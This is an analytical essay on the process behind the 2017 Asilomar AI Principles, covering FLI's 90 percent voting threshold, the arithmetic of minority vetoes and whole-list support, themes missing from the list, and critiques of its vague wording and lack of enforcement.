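Most of the named testimony comes from FLI's own interviews. FLI was promoting the list, and Conn usually asked people why they had signed, which left out anyone who had declined. The interviews are still useful because some signatories were frank. Weld, for example, said he had wanted to make a point at Asilomar but "never really found the right time" for it. He expected machines to surpass people at many specific tasks long before anyone built a general intelligence, and thought the meeting had neglected the risks of these narrower systems. Only twelve of the fifteen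 people interviewed are among the 156 whom Conn names as participants.

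## What did the 90 percent rule require?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that the final poll produced a list of 23 principles, "each of which received support from at least 90% of the conference ...". Gizmodo wrote that the organisers kept a principle only if at least 90 percent of the attendees agreed with it. Neither statement makes clear whose answers were included in the percentage or how firm an answer had to be to count as support.

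### Ninety percent of whom?

Read literally, both sentences refer to everyone who came. FLI also writes that it surveyed "the full set of attendees", but some may not have replied. The percentage could be a share of everyone present, of everyone who answered the poll, or of everyone who answered the question on a particular principle.

The level of support depends on who is counted. At a hypothetical conference with 130 attendees, 80 return the form. If 72 of them support a principle, that is 90 percent of those who returned the form but only 55 percent of attendees. If eight of the 80 skip the question and 65 of the other 72 support the principle, that is 90 percent of those who answered the question, 81 percent of those who returned the form and 50 percent of attendees.

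The number of people at Asilomar is uncertain. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) names 140 people in the caption to the group photograph and six more who arrived later, for a total of 146. Conn's programme has 156. To reach 90 percent, a principle needed 132 supporters by Tegmark's count and 141 by Conn's.

If FLI counted everyone present, not replying had the same effect as voting against. Sixteen people from Conn's list could have removed every principle by leaving early or ignoring the form, even if everyone else supported all of them. Since 23 principles passed, either more than nine in ten attendees replied or FLI calculated the percentage from the replies. The second seems more likely, because organisers who got forms back from nearly everyone in such a busy group would have had good reason to mention it.

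FLI's phrase "level of support" suggests that the form offered degrees of agreement, in which case the organisers had to decide where support began. The computer scientist Dan Weld's comment on Capability Caution, the principle against strong assumptions about the limits of AI, shows why this matters. He began with "I agree!", then added, "Yet this principle bothers me", because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was close. Weld was speaking as a signatory, and nobody has reported how he voted. A voter with the same mixed feelings would probably have ticked "yes" on a yes-or-no form, but might have chosen the middle of a five-point scale.

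### When did FLI choose the threshold?

FLI's sentence would be true even if the organisers noticed only after seeing the results that the 23 most popular principles all had at least 90 percent support. Gizmodo's version implies a rule, since it says the organisers wanted "to set a high bar". It also says that "perfect consensus was not expected", which fits a plan to accept less than unanimity. This is some evidence that FLI chose the threshold in advance. But Gizmodo was writing after the event, and organisers who had settled on a cutoff while reading the results could easily have described it to a journalist as a rule.

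The original account from January 2017 might have explained what the 90 percent rule required, but the five sentences of it that the Future of Life Institute's newsletter and Grebey preserved do not mention the threshold.

FLI's earlier practice doesn't clarify the rule much. According to Tegmark, before the 2015 Puerto Rico conference FLI collected ideas for AI safety research, asked for comments and condensed the ideas into a document, which participants then improved at the meeting. The process at Asilomar was nearly the same, but Tegmark mentions no vote on individual items or threshold for Puerto Rico. FLI tested support there by passing round an open letter, which "almost everyone signed". The numerical rule therefore seems to have been new in 2017, and FLI could have adopted it at any point before publication.

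The numbers are weak evidence that the organisers fixed the percentage in advance and accepted however many principles met it. Someone aiming for a particular length would more likely have stopped at a round number such as 20 or 25 than at 23. However, people who choose a cutoff after seeing the results also like round percentages such as 90.

The point at which the organisers chose the cutoff affects how much freedom they had over which principles made the list, but not how much support the 23 principles had. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten candidate principles had at least 95 percent support, thirteen had between 90 and 95, and eight had between 85 and 90. A cutoff of 95 percent would have produced a list of ten, 90 percent a list of 23 and 85 percent a list of 31. Organisers who had already seen these figures could have picked the list they liked best.

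FLI and Gizmodo both report that every principle on the list had at least 90 percent support, but neither reports that every candidate with that much support made the list. FLI could have dropped one because it repeated another or fitted badly with the rest, so a subject's absence from the 23 principles does not prove that it failed the poll.

### Eleven votes out of a hundred

With 100 voters, ten can withhold support from a principle and it still passes with exactly 90 percent. If an eleventh withholds support, the principle is dropped, however strongly the other 89 support it.

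The number of people needed to block a principle grows with the number of voters FLI counted. It is nine out of 80, 15 out of 146 and 16 out of 156. FLI had nine local organisers at the conference. If they all voted and only 80 people replied, they could have removed any principle by themselves, though nothing suggests that they did.

Eleven people in a hundred can block a principle they dislike, but they need 79 others to add one they want. When opinion on a subject is divided, no principle is adopted, which suits whoever wants none. Tegmark lists DeepMind, Google, Facebook, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Baidu among the companies represented at Asilomar. If employees of such companies had made up 11 of 100 voters and had all opposed a duty to publish safety failures, for example, no such duty could have reached the list, even with everyone else in favour. A shared interest would have been enough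 to produce this result without any coordination.

Objectors can remove a principle without agreeing on what is wrong with it. Four voters might find it too weak, four might find it too strong, and three might think it badly written. A stronger text would have satisfied some of them, and a weaker text would have satisfied others. If the organisers only count support, they cannot distinguish this group from eleven people who reject the idea altogether.

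All five longer-term principles passed, including those on superintelligence and on systems that improve themselves. So for each one, at most a tenth of the voters FLI counted withheld support. Either few voters objected to these subjects, or some with doubts supported the wording anyway.

### Agreement on each principle and agreement on the list

FLI applied the rule to each principle separately, so it doesn't follow that 90 percent of participants supported the Asilomar AI Principles as a whole.

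If every principle has at least 90 percent support, up to a tenth of the voters may not support any given one. Those voters could be different people for each principle, so the share who support all of any k principles is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 0.1k. That minimum is 80 percent for two principles, 50 percent for five, 10 percent for nine and zero for ten. For example, with 100 voters, voters 1 to 10 could reject only the first principle, voters 11 to 20 only the second, and so on. Every principle would then have exactly 90 percent support, but nobody would support all ten.

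If 100 people voted, each of the 23 principles could pass with ten rejections, for a total of 230. Seventy people could reject two principles each and thirty could reject three each. FLI would then have published all 23 even though no participant supported the full list.

The rule also guarantees a minimum level of support. With 100 voters, it allows at most 230 rejections, or 2.3 each on average, so the average voter supported at least 20.7 of the 23 principles. At most 23 voters can have rejected ten or more, because 24 would need 240 rejections, so at least 77 must have supported 14 or more. These figures assume that the same people answered every question, and the guarantees are weaker if many skipped some. The rule therefore shows that participants broadly favoured the collection, but not how many accepted all of it.

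One way to estimate the share of voters who supported all 23 principles is to assume that votes were independent, meaning that a person's vote on one principle doesn't help predict their vote on another. That share is then the product of the levels of support for each principle. If each principle had exactly 90 percent support, about 9 percent of voters (0.9 to the 23rd power) would have supported all 23. If each had 97 percent, about half would have.

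| Support for every principle | Lowest possible share supporting all 23 | Share if votes were independent | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 9% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 31% | 95% |
| 97% | 31% | 50% | 97% |
| 99% | 77% | 79% | 99% |

The lowest possible share of people who supported all 23 principles rises above zero only once support for each principle passes about 95.7 percent. FLI published the threshold but not the results, so any row of the table could be closest to what happened. A mixture of rows is more likely than any single row, since some principles must have been more popular than others.

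### Why real votes are correlated

A person's votes on different principles are not independent, so a vote on one helps to predict the votes on others. A voter who considers superintelligence a distraction has a reason to reject several of the longer-term principles. Some people tick "agree" for every item on a form, and others distrust lists of principles in general.

Shared information can have a similar effect. *Survey of AI safety*, a questionnaire for people attending an AI safety event, acknowledged that recent reading had shaped the answers but judged the effect modest, partly because many attendees had probably replied before they opened the memos written for the event. The effect was probably larger at Asilomar, where FLI ran its final poll after two days in which people had heard many of the same talks and discussed the principles in small groups.

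When the same people do most of the rejecting, more voters are left who accept everything. In the extreme case, the same ten voters out of 100 reject all 23 principles and the other 90 support all of them. A less extreme case could follow the three groups into which FLI sorted the principles. If ten voters reject all the research principles, ten others reject all those on ethics and values, and another ten reject all the longer-term ones, every principle still has 90 percent support. Seventy voters then support the whole list, compared with about nine if votes were independent.

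Correlation can also lower the share of voters who supported the whole list. Out of politeness, voters might each object only to the one or two principles they liked least. The rejections would then be spread over many people, and the share supporting the whole list could fall well below 9 percent.

Clustered objections also strengthen the minority veto. If objections are scattered, an occasional principle might fail because eleven voters in a hundred happened to reject it. But if the same eleven reject all the longer-term principles for one shared reason, they remove the entire subject. So when like-minded voters object together, more people support every principle on the surviving list, but just over a tenth of the voters can decide which subjects it covers.

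FLI could have measured agreement on the whole list directly, by counting the forms that supported all 23 principles or by asking a final question about the list. Signing the principles was close to answering that question, but it was optional and open to people who had not been at Asilomar. People could also sign with reservations, as Weld did.

The 90 percent rule set a minimum level of support for each Asilomar principle but gave no figure for support of the whole list. Impact Ethics' *Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* (2024) describes a different approach, used by a task force of 29 researchers that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists convened on research with dangerous pathogens. All 29 endorsed a common framework of ethical obligations, such as using less risky methods where appropriate, but they "were not asked to endorse every finding" in the final report, so readers cannot tell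 which findings each member accepted.

### How competing versions affect the count

When breakout groups rewrote a candidate principle in different ways, the final poll included every version. How this affected the result depends on what the poll form asked.

If voters judged each version separately, an idea that the groups had worded in several ways had several chances to reach 90 percent. It would survive if one wording got 86 percent and another got 91, but not if only the less popular wording had reached the poll. If each wording had an even and independent chance of passing, an idea with three wordings would have had an 87.5 percent chance of getting at least one through. The real advantage would have been smaller, because similar texts tend to pass or fail together.

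If voters instead had to choose one version of a principle, a wording could have reached 90 percent only if almost nobody preferred another. If 50 of 100 voters chose one wording, 45 chose another and five chose neither, 95 percent would have wanted some principle on the subject, but neither wording would have come near the threshold. FLI writes that it measured support "for each version of each principle", which fits separate judgements much better than a forced choice.

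Judging each wording separately can still split support if some voters will accept only one version. If 76 of 100 voters would accept either wording, 12 only the first, and 12 only the second, each version gets 88 votes and fails, although everyone supports the idea in some form. A run-off between the two would not help, since 12 people would still reject the winner. Only a third wording that satisfied most of the other 24 voters could pass, and at that stage nobody could propose one.

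Two versions of a principle could also both pass. In that case FLI presumably kept the more popular one, though it doesn't say so. It could also have kept both as separate principles. Shared Benefit and Shared Prosperity are close enough in meaning to have started as rival versions of one principle, but there is no record that they did.

### How demanding is 90 percent?

Delphi studies are a natural comparison for the 90 percent rule. In these studies, researchers survey a panel of experts several times, usually anonymously, and report the group's answers to the panel between rounds. Panel members can then revise their opinions, and the researchers can reword or drop statements. These studies have no standard threshold for consensus, but figures between 70 and 80 percent are common. The table shows what different thresholds mean for 100 voters.

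| Support required | Voters needed to remove a statement | Number of statements at which the guarantee that someone supports all of them runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 31 | 4 |
| 75% | 26 | 4 |
| 80% | 21 | 5 |
| 90% | 11 | 10 |
| 95% | 6 | 20 |

FLI's threshold was therefore high, and a minority could remove a principle with less than half the votes it would have needed under a 75 percent rule. FLI's procedure was also harsher because a principle could not be reconsidered after the final poll, whereas a Delphi panel can reconsider a statement that gets 85 percent in the first round, perhaps in better wording.

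The percentages don't always measure the same thing, however. Many medical studies that use the Delphi method ask panellists to score each item from 1 to 9. A common rule accepts an item if at least 70 percent score it 7 or higher and fewer than 15 percent score it 3 or lower. That rule counts only strong support, so if FLI also counted mild approval, 90 percent at Asilomar could have been easier to reach than 70 percent under that rule. Delphi studies can also overstate agreement, because panellists who disagree may drop out between rounds.

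FLI was not alone in publishing so little about its method. Medical researchers have written reporting guidelines for consensus studies because published studies often leave out information readers need to judge them.

How demanding a threshold is also depends on the statement it applies to. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues found in *Increasing consensus* that 91 percent of respondents in Europe and the United States agreed that "AI is a technology that requires careful management". These were members of the public who had not worked toward agreement at a conference or in breakout groups. The statement partly resembles Asilomar principle 20, which calls for people to plan for and manage advanced AI with appropriate care. A statement this general can meet a 90 percent rule even in a very mixed population.

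### A survey with published numbers

A 2023 survey by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) allows a closer comparison. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports experts' views on 50 statements about what AGI laboratories, the companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, should do. The researchers invited 92 people from these companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents could strongly or somewhat agree, strongly or somewhat disagree, neither agree nor disagree, or answer "I don't know".

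On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements. For the typical statement, 85.2 percent of those who answered somewhat or strongly agreed, and only 4.6 percent disagreed. Agreement reached 98 percent on seven practices, including outside audits of AI models and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. But 98 percent of 51 replies is 50 people, or 54 percent of the 92 the researchers invited. Schuett and colleagues described their 55 percent response rate as high for a survey of AI experts.

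"Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance: A survey of expert opinion" reported the results for all 50 of its statements and did not remove any for falling below a threshold. Under a rule requiring 90 percent agreement among everyone who answered a statement, at least twelve of the 50 would have failed, judging from the published shares of people who disagreed, chose neither or didn't know. The twelve would have included statements on notifying other laboratories, avoiding sudden jumps in capability, not making unsafe models openly available, and notifying a government body before releasing a model. No statement had more than 16.2 percent disagreement, and most of the twelve would have failed largely because of people who had no firm opinion. If the form at Asilomar offered a neutral answer, uncertain attendees could have removed a principle that hardly anyone opposed.

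The level of agreement with the statement on notifying other laboratories depends heavily on the denominator. Of those who answered, 13.2 percent disagreed, 28.9 percent chose neither and 15.8 percent did not know, which leaves about 42 percent who agreed. Agreement rises to 50 percent without the "I don't know" answers, and to 76 percent among those who either agreed or disagreed. The statement was probably one of the 20 that respondents could skip, since the percentages fit 38 answers rather than 51. The 16 people who agreed were 17 percent of everyone invited.

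The survey also gives some evidence that votes are correlated. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement across the 50 statements was 1.54 among people from AGI laboratories, 1.36 among people from civil society and 1.16 among people from universities. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any single statement, but with only 51 respondents, moderate differences would have been hard to detect. The overall gap suggests that some groups were more inclined to agree in general.

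No direct successor from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) is a different kind of poll, conducted with 1,004 likely voters in the United States on 19 and 20 February 2026. The published results include the sample size, the dates, the weighting and a margin of error of 4.7 percent. A margin of error would make no sense for the final poll at Asilomar, because FLI asked everyone in the group instead of drawing a sample. The equivalent information would be how many attendees replied.

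## What did the process leave out?

No rejected principle appears in the public record. In its account of the process, the Future of Life Institute names none and gives no vote counts. Scott Alexander quotes no drafts in his notes on Slate Star Codex. The attendees Yoshua Bengio, Joshua Greene, Patrick Lin and Bart Selman don't mention a dropped principle in their interviews. A few phrases may survive from earlier versions of the list, but each has another possible explanation.

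### Possible traces of earlier versions

Bengio's interview appeared on 19 January 2017, eleven days after the conference. He told Conn that it might not be technically feasible to explain AI decisions in the way some people wanted, and that a careless demand for explanations could end up "barring machine learning from publicly used systems". Conn did not print the sentence Bengio was responding to. The only published principle that requires an explanation, number 8, applies to judicial decisions, so he may have had in mind a broader candidate principle that was not adopted. He may also have been worried about where number 8 could lead.

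Principle 9, Responsibility, appears in at least three wordings. In the published text, designers and builders have "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape the moral implications of their systems. In *Susan Schneider Interview*, Conn (2017) quoted it to Schneider, a philosopher, as "the obligation and responsibility". This is more likely a copying error than a rejected version, because the interview appeared three months after the final text, though "obligation" is stronger than "opportunity" and could come from a competing draft. In *John C. Havens Interview*, published the same day, Conn (2017) printed principle 9 with "for the responsibility and opportunity", which does not fit the grammar of the sentence, and principle 16 with "delegate positions" in place of "delegate decisions".

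The conference programme provides better evidence of an omission. In Conn's programme, the sessions on economics, human-level AI and law are each headed by a question, and versions of all three appear in Principle 2, Research Funding, as examples of what researchers should study. For the law session, the organisers asked how to make "legal systems, international treaties and algorithms" fairer, more ethical and more efficient. The matching question in Principle 2 covers only "our legal systems". FLI published the programme on 12 January but must have planned the sessions earlier, at about the time it was revising the list, so it is unclear which wording came first. Either way, the organisers linked fairness to algorithms in the programme but not in the principles.

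### Comparing the list with other proposals

Without drafts, the next best method is to check the 23 principles for proposals that people made at about the same time. The table starts with proposals from the White House and IEEE reports, which FLI probably read, then adds themes from the conference and from comments on the list. A theme counts as present if a principle states it, partly present if a principle covers only some cases or raises it as a research question, and absent if no principle raises it.

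| Theme | Raised by | Result | Wording relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on ethical, legal and social questions | White House | Present | 2: "economics, law, ethics, and social studies" |
| People's access to their own data | IEEE | Present | 12: "access, manage and control the data they generate" |
| Building safety in early, because it is hard to add later | IEEE | Partly | 10: "designed so that" goals align with human values |
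| Audit trails for autonomous weapons | IEEE | Partly | 7: "possible to ascertain why" a system caused harm |
| Third-party evaluation of value alignment | IEEE | Absent | 10: "assured to align", with no evaluator named |
| Shared datasets for research | White House | Absent | 4: "cooperation, trust and transparency", with no mention of data |
| A lasting supply of AI researchers | White House | Absent | None |
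| Discrimination and bias | Conference | Absent | 2: "more fair", of legal systems; 11: "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity" |
| Measures for displaced workers | Conference | Partly | 2: "maintaining people's resources and purpose", as a question; 15: "shared broadly" |
| Enforcement | Gizmodo | Absent | 13, 21 and 22: "must", with nobody named to enforce it |
| Public oversight | Gizmodo | Partly | 8: "auditable by a competent human authority", for judicial decisions |
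| Public participation in decisions | Selman | Absent | 3: "AI researchers and policy-makers"; 16: "Humans should choose" |
| Openness to the public about the purpose and means of advanced AI | Hibbard | Partly | 4: transparency "among researchers and developers"; 7 and 8 |
| Moral status of AI systems | Schneider | Partly | 2: "what legal and ethical status should it have?" |
| Responsibility of organisations | Havens | Partly | 9: "Designers and builders" |

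The rows are a selection, so they can't be used to work out what share of the reports' recommendations survived. A more generous reading would also count some of the absent themes as covered. For example, discrimination violates people's rights, so Principle 11 arguably covers it without naming it. Even so, three of the six absent themes (outside evaluation, enforcement and public participation) would have given people outside the development teams some power over those teams.

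Selman made the most direct case for public participation, though he had helped organise the conference. He told Conn that the meetings consisted largely of academics and technology pioneers, and that "ultimately, policymakers and the public have to decide". *Getting democracy wrong*, a later critique that draws lessons from biotechnology, singles out the Asilomar list because so many of its signatories are wealthy and powerful. It also counts the list among "industry-driven principles", a label that fits the sponsors and many speakers better than it fits FLI, a non-profit.

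Havens directed the IEEE initiative on the ethics of AI, so he was better placed than most readers to notice what FLI had left out of IEEE's report. He told Conn that the principles were "fantastic" in general and did not complain of missing recommendations. But he wanted Principle 9 to cover organisations and manufacturers as well as designers and builders. He argued that engineers often receive blueprints and an order to build, and can only blow the whistle or quit if they have moral reservations. Greene saw the same principle as a remedy for such problems, because engineers, managers and lawmakers could no longer treat safety as someone else's job. His reading works best if "designers and builders" includes companies, which FLI does not specify.

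### What an absence can show

If a theme is missing, the list's signers did not commit themselves to it, but this does not mean anyone opposed it. FLI could have dropped the theme or merged it into a broader one while condensing the source reports. A breakout group could have removed it while rewording a principle, or too few voters could have supported it in the final poll. Perhaps nobody proposed it.

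Comparing the drafts would show when a theme was dropped. If it was on the long list but not on the first condensed list, the organisers removed it. If it was on the revised list but not in the final poll, it was dropped at Asilomar. If it was in the poll but not among the 23, either it fell short of 90 percent support or FLI left it out for another reason.

The remaining evidence is about how familiar the attendees were with a theme and how much they disagreed about it. For bias and displaced workers, that evidence is good enough to rank the explanations.

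### Why bias is missing

The attendees knew about algorithmic bias. Alexander lists "biased algorithms" among the conference's subjects and reports repeated complaints that machine learning systems cannot give reasons for their choices. His example is an inmate who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody can find out. Selman recalled talks about automated decisions on parole and mortgages. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who later that year founded the AI Now Institute to study the social effects of AI, were both there. Crawford spoke on the law panel on the last morning, after the breakout groups had finished, but she and others could have raised bias earlier, in the survey or at a table. It is therefore hard to believe that nobody thought of it.

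A general statement against unfair discrimination would also have been unlikely to fail in the final poll. At least 90 percent supported Principle 11, on dignity and rights, and such a statement would surely have appealed to the same people. A more demanding version, such as a duty to test every system for bias before release, could have failed.

FLI or a breakout group most likely folded fairness into broader or neighbouring principles. The organisers had written the idea down in the programme's question about fair algorithms, but a shorter version of the question omits it. The worry about parole may have ended up in Principle 8, but that principle requires only an explanation. A system that treats one group worse than another would comply if a court could get a full and auditable explanation of it. Bengio came closest to stating the missing principle when he told Conn that the complexity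 of AI should not become "a tool for abusing minorities" or people who cannot understand how it works.

### Why the list has no remedy for lost work

The organisers gave the economics of automation a three-hour session on the afternoon of 6 January. Alexander reported that most of the economists were convinced that technological unemployment had already begun. Cade Metz reported in Wired that AI researchers stopped Andrew McAfee of MIT in the hallways to warn him that he was underestimating the pace of change. Yet FLI raises the subject in Principle 2 only as a question for research, and no principle proposes retraining, income support or any other measure.

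The attendees seem to have agreed much more about the problem than about the remedy. Dan Weld, in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with its account, wanted "some kind of guaranteed health-care, education and basic income". McAfee, according to Metz, believed that a universal basic income would only make things worse. Slate Star Codex reported that many of the economists were enthusiastic about teaching unemployed truck drivers to write code. Alexander wondered how that could work when, by his figures, 30 to 50 percent of children fail high school algebra.

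Under the 90 percent rule, any of these remedies could have failed if eleven attendees in a hundred doubted it, so the final poll is a more plausible explanation for their omission than for the omission of bias. But nothing shows that a remedy ever reached the poll. The source reports may not have included one, since the White House had promised a separate report on automation and jobs, and attendees who had heard the disagreement may not have bothered to propose one. The poll could then have discouraged specific remedies without anyone voting against them. Supporters and opponents of basic income could both accept Principle 15, Shared Prosperity.

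### The moral status of AI systems

Moral status came up at Asilomar, though perhaps not seriously. According to Alexander, People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners "got a couple of shout-outs". As its name suggests, the group is concerned with how programs that learn from numerical rewards and penalties are treated. An expert replied that the problem was trivial, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change what a program does. For example, a trainer could replace +10 and −10 with +30 and +10 to avoid penalties.

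If a task continues indefinitely and future rewards count for less by a factor γ (below 1) at each step, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every strategy, so the best strategy stays the best. This can fail for tasks that end at different times, because longer runs include the constant more times. Alexander was not sure that the trick would affect a program's experiences, if it had any, or that anyone in the discussion was serious.

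Schneider, whom Conn does not list among the participants, said that the principles did not discuss machines that might have "an inner world or feel". She argued for adding the subject because selling a conscious machine "could be tantamount to slavery", and because consciousness could affect safety by making a powerful system either more compassionate or less predictable. She was right that no principle mentions consciousness, but principle 2 includes the question of what "legal and ethical status" AI should have. Unlike the other three questions in principle 2, this one has no counterpart among the programme's session headings, so it may have come from the survey or a breakout group. If it did, the process added the theme of AI's status, though only as a question for researchers.

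### Enforcement and updating

Gizmodo wrote in 2017 that there was "no provision to have these guidelines enforced or updated", and no call for institutional or governmental oversight. The first point is correct. Principle 22, for example, requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve themselves, but nobody has the job of imposing them. The principles also have no review date, and the rules on the Future of Life Institute's discussion page cover the tone and relevance of comments but contain no procedure for changing a principle. The second point is nearly correct. Under principle 8 a human authority can audit explanations of judicial decisions, and principle 2 includes a question about how legal systems can manage the risks of AI, but neither calls for a government to supervise developers.

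The Future of Life Institute had not set out to write regulations. In its newsletter, it quoted the organisers' hope that the principles would supply "aspirational goals". This explains why the principles include no penalties, but not why they don't call for oversight, since government inspection of advanced AI systems could also be an aspirational goal.

Greene defended starting with norms. He told Conn that nobody yet knew which company or country would control the most powerful AI, so people could still agree on fair terms before anyone had a strong selfish reason to reject them. He compared this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that fair arrangements are those people would choose without knowing their own position. Greene also expected that whoever gained the power "might feel differently" afterwards. That is as good a reason to decide who will enforce the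 norms as it is to agree on them early.

Lin thought norms could work without legal punishment. He told Gizmodo that the United States, for example, had "so far" followed the Ottawa Treaty's ban on anti-personnel landmines without joining it. He was less optimistic when he spoke to Conn, saying that if principles were the "primary line of defense" then "we're going to be in for a rough ride". He also pointed out that doctors and lawyers need licences and training, so their professions can impose a code of ethics, whereas anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer. An enforcement clause in 2017 would therefore have had no professional body to rely on.

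Governments could still have provided the missing enforcement. Schneider suggested that the United States regulate AI products before sale, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs, though she said she didn't have "the slightest idea" how to implement the principles worldwide. A Quartz article compares the 2017 list with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where experts estimated the risks of different experiments and matched precautions to them. Their agreement was specific enough for the government to enforce, and it helped form the basis of official US guidelines in July 1976. The AI principles would need another round of drafting before a government could enforce them.

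### Garbowski's critique

Marcin Garbowski, a philosopher at the John Paul II Catholic University of Lublin, considered the principles a good starting point but not enough to make relations between people and AI safe. He argued that a workable set of guidelines needs defined terms, a consistent system of values, laws with effective supervision, and independent institutions that assess the results.

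Garbowski's complaint about definitions is well founded. FLI does not define "beneficial", "human values", "superintelligence" or "common good". Principle 22 comes closest to giving a definition, since it describes the self-improving systems it covers by what they do.

He also found "no hint at a particular axiological system", meaning a theory of what is valuable. This is only partly fair. Number 11 lists dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, and Lin told Conn that numbers 1 and 14 implicitly lean towards consequentialism. That theory judges actions by their results and can permit harming a few to benefit many. So the list contains values, and perhaps traces of two conflicting theories, but no way to choose between them when, say, the greatest shared benefit would require violating someone's rights. FLI acknowledged part of this gap by including the question of which values AI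 should align with among the research topics in number 2.

Garbowski's demands for law and independent assessment repeat Gizmodo's observation more systematically, and the text supports him on both. His demand for a value system is harder to meet. He wanted its axioms precise enough to translate into programmers' language, but conceded that a unified framework might be impossible because naturalists and theists start from different views of what a human being is. He still suspected that the right values would be closer to an objective truth than to a "democratic consensus". If he is right, FLI's procedure could not have supplied the values he thought were missing, because a poll measures only agreement.

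### Olivér's critique

Gábor Olivér (2022) objects to the principles' whole approach in *Critique of the Asilomar AI Principles*. He argues that evolution tends towards more complex organisation, so today's humans are probably not its end point. He thinks that limiting AI to protect humanity, as the principles try to do, can at most buy time, because technical progress makes systems more autonomous. He therefore calls for a "Second Foundation" to reconcile humanity's future with both evolution and AI, which in practice would mean that humans adapt too.

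All 23 principles concern AI, its developers or its effects on society, and none is about adapting humans to AI. Schneider noticed a related gap in safety, telling Conn that people with enhanced intelligence might be needed to understand a superintelligent system and foresee its behaviour. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted that humans will merge with AI, spoke at the conference and could have proposed a principle on human adaptation, but there is no record that anyone did.

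Olivér overstates how much the principles limit AI. Number 22 calls for control of self-improving systems and number 23 restricts the purposes of superintelligence, but most of the others concern how people should build and use AI, and none sets a ceiling on its capabilities. His prediction that the approach can only buy time also depends on the claim that growing autonomy is inevitable, whereas number 16 is based on the assumption that people can choose whether to delegate decisions to machines. Biological evolution doesn't show which is right, because natural selection has no goal and often produces simpler organisms. Olivér has identified a serious omission if competition forces companies and armies to hand over decisions whatever they prefer, but if people can still refuse, an agreement about when to refuse is more useful than he allows.

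## Did the search for agreement weaken the wording?

The 90 percent rule may have shaped the wording of the principles as well as the choice of subjects. If eleven voters in a hundred could block a sentence, drafters had a reason to write sentences that hardly anyone would reject. The final poll could also have favored milder wording. Where it offered a strong and a mild version of one principle, the mild one would usually have scored higher, because most people who accept a strong demand also accept a milder one. If both versions passed and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept the more popular one, it would usually have kept the milder text.

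No draft is public, so nobody can check this directly. But the published text has three features that help a sentence win broad agreement: clauses that limit a demand, terms that readers can define for themselves, and statements about uncertainty in place of statements of fact.

### Qualifying clauses

Under principle 6, Safety, AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The first half is uncontroversial. Joshua Greene, the Harvard psychologist, called it "kind of a no-brainer" when he spoke to Conn, and Patrick Lin asked Conn who could object to it. Verification is the part that could burden a developer, and the qualifying clause applies only to that part.

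John Havens of the IEEE initiative told Conn that "verifiably" was his favourite part of Principle 6. Two people who disagree about what "safe" means can still go through a checklist together and see which items are missing. He would have deleted "applicable and feasible", which he thought "kind of destroy the sentence". He imagined a company calling the principle inapplicable because its terms and conditions cover the personal data, or infeasible because its system works underwater and is hard to reach. The principle doesn't assign anyone to decide what is feasible, so in practice the developer decides.

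Without the clause, though, a strict reader could have taken principle 6 to forbid most systems that use machine learning. Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained that formal verification proves, under certain assumptions, that a system will satisfy stated constraints (Conn 2017, *Anca Dragan Interview*). The method is hard to scale to complex or learned behaviour, and people easily forget to state a constraint that matters. Greene thought that mathematical proof of safety might be impossible. The clause may therefore record a technical limit that the drafters already knew about, rather than a result of bargaining.

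FLI could have used stronger wording and asked developers to keep a system out of dangerous uses if nobody can verify its safety. The published sentence lets them go ahead even if verification turns out to be infeasible. There is no record that anyone proposed the stronger version.

Principle 13 similarly rules out only uses of personal data that "unreasonably" curtail liberty, and principle 10 covers only "highly" autonomous systems. Principle 12, however, includes a right to control personal data with no qualifying clause, even though Google and Facebook, which depend on such data, had people at Asilomar. If the search for agreement always softened demands on those present, it should have softened this one. But principle 12 does not specify who has to grant the right, which may have made it easier to support.

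### Undefined terms

Principle 1 gives the goal of AI research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Lin told Conn that "beneficial" means different things to different people, and that it is rare to benefit everybody. A system that makes food cheaper by replacing farm workers helps shoppers and harms the workers. Two voters could disagree about whether to build it and still both support principle 1.

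Havens liked the word "beneficial" because it makes people ask who benefits. He also described a way to define it, by picking existing measures of wellbeing, such as those in the OECD's Better Life Index, and calling a system beneficial if it raises them. A principle that named an index would have been easier to apply, but voters who disliked that index would have had a reason to withhold support.

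"Undirected" is no clearer. Susan Craw, an AI researcher in Aberdeen, called the wording "a little strange" in an interview with the Future of Life Institute (*Susan Craw Interview*). The lawyer Richard Stevens pointed out on the website Mind Matters that "undirected" and "beneficial" are not opposites, so a careless reader may conclude that any directed intelligence is beneficial. He asked similar questions about the "satisfactory" explanation and "competent" authority in principle 8, and concluded that the principles would hand power to a class of experts. He is right that an undefined term leaves the decision to whoever applies it. But apart from principle 8, the text does little to give that decision to experts, and a court or an elected government could also make it.

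Principle 21 requires planning and mitigation efforts for AI risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact". Lin asked whether this meant the probability of a disaster, the damage it would do or the two combined. He gave the example of a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 percent, or one in a hundred million. If it killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected number of deaths would be 75. A 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 7,500 people has the same expected number of deaths.

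- Someone who goes by expected deaths gives the two risks equal effort.
- Someone who goes by damage gives the catastrophe a million times as much effort as the accident.
- Someone who goes by probability gives the accident a million times as much effort as the catastrophe.

Lin worried that very large numbers "break the math". If planners also count a hundred trillion possible future people, the expected toll of the catastrophe rises from 75 to a million, even though its probability is unchanged. A reader trained in statistics might answer that "expected impact" already means probability multiplied by damage, so the principle is less open to interpretation than Lin suggested. That reader would still have to decide whose lives to count, and other readers will take "expected" to mean "anticipated".

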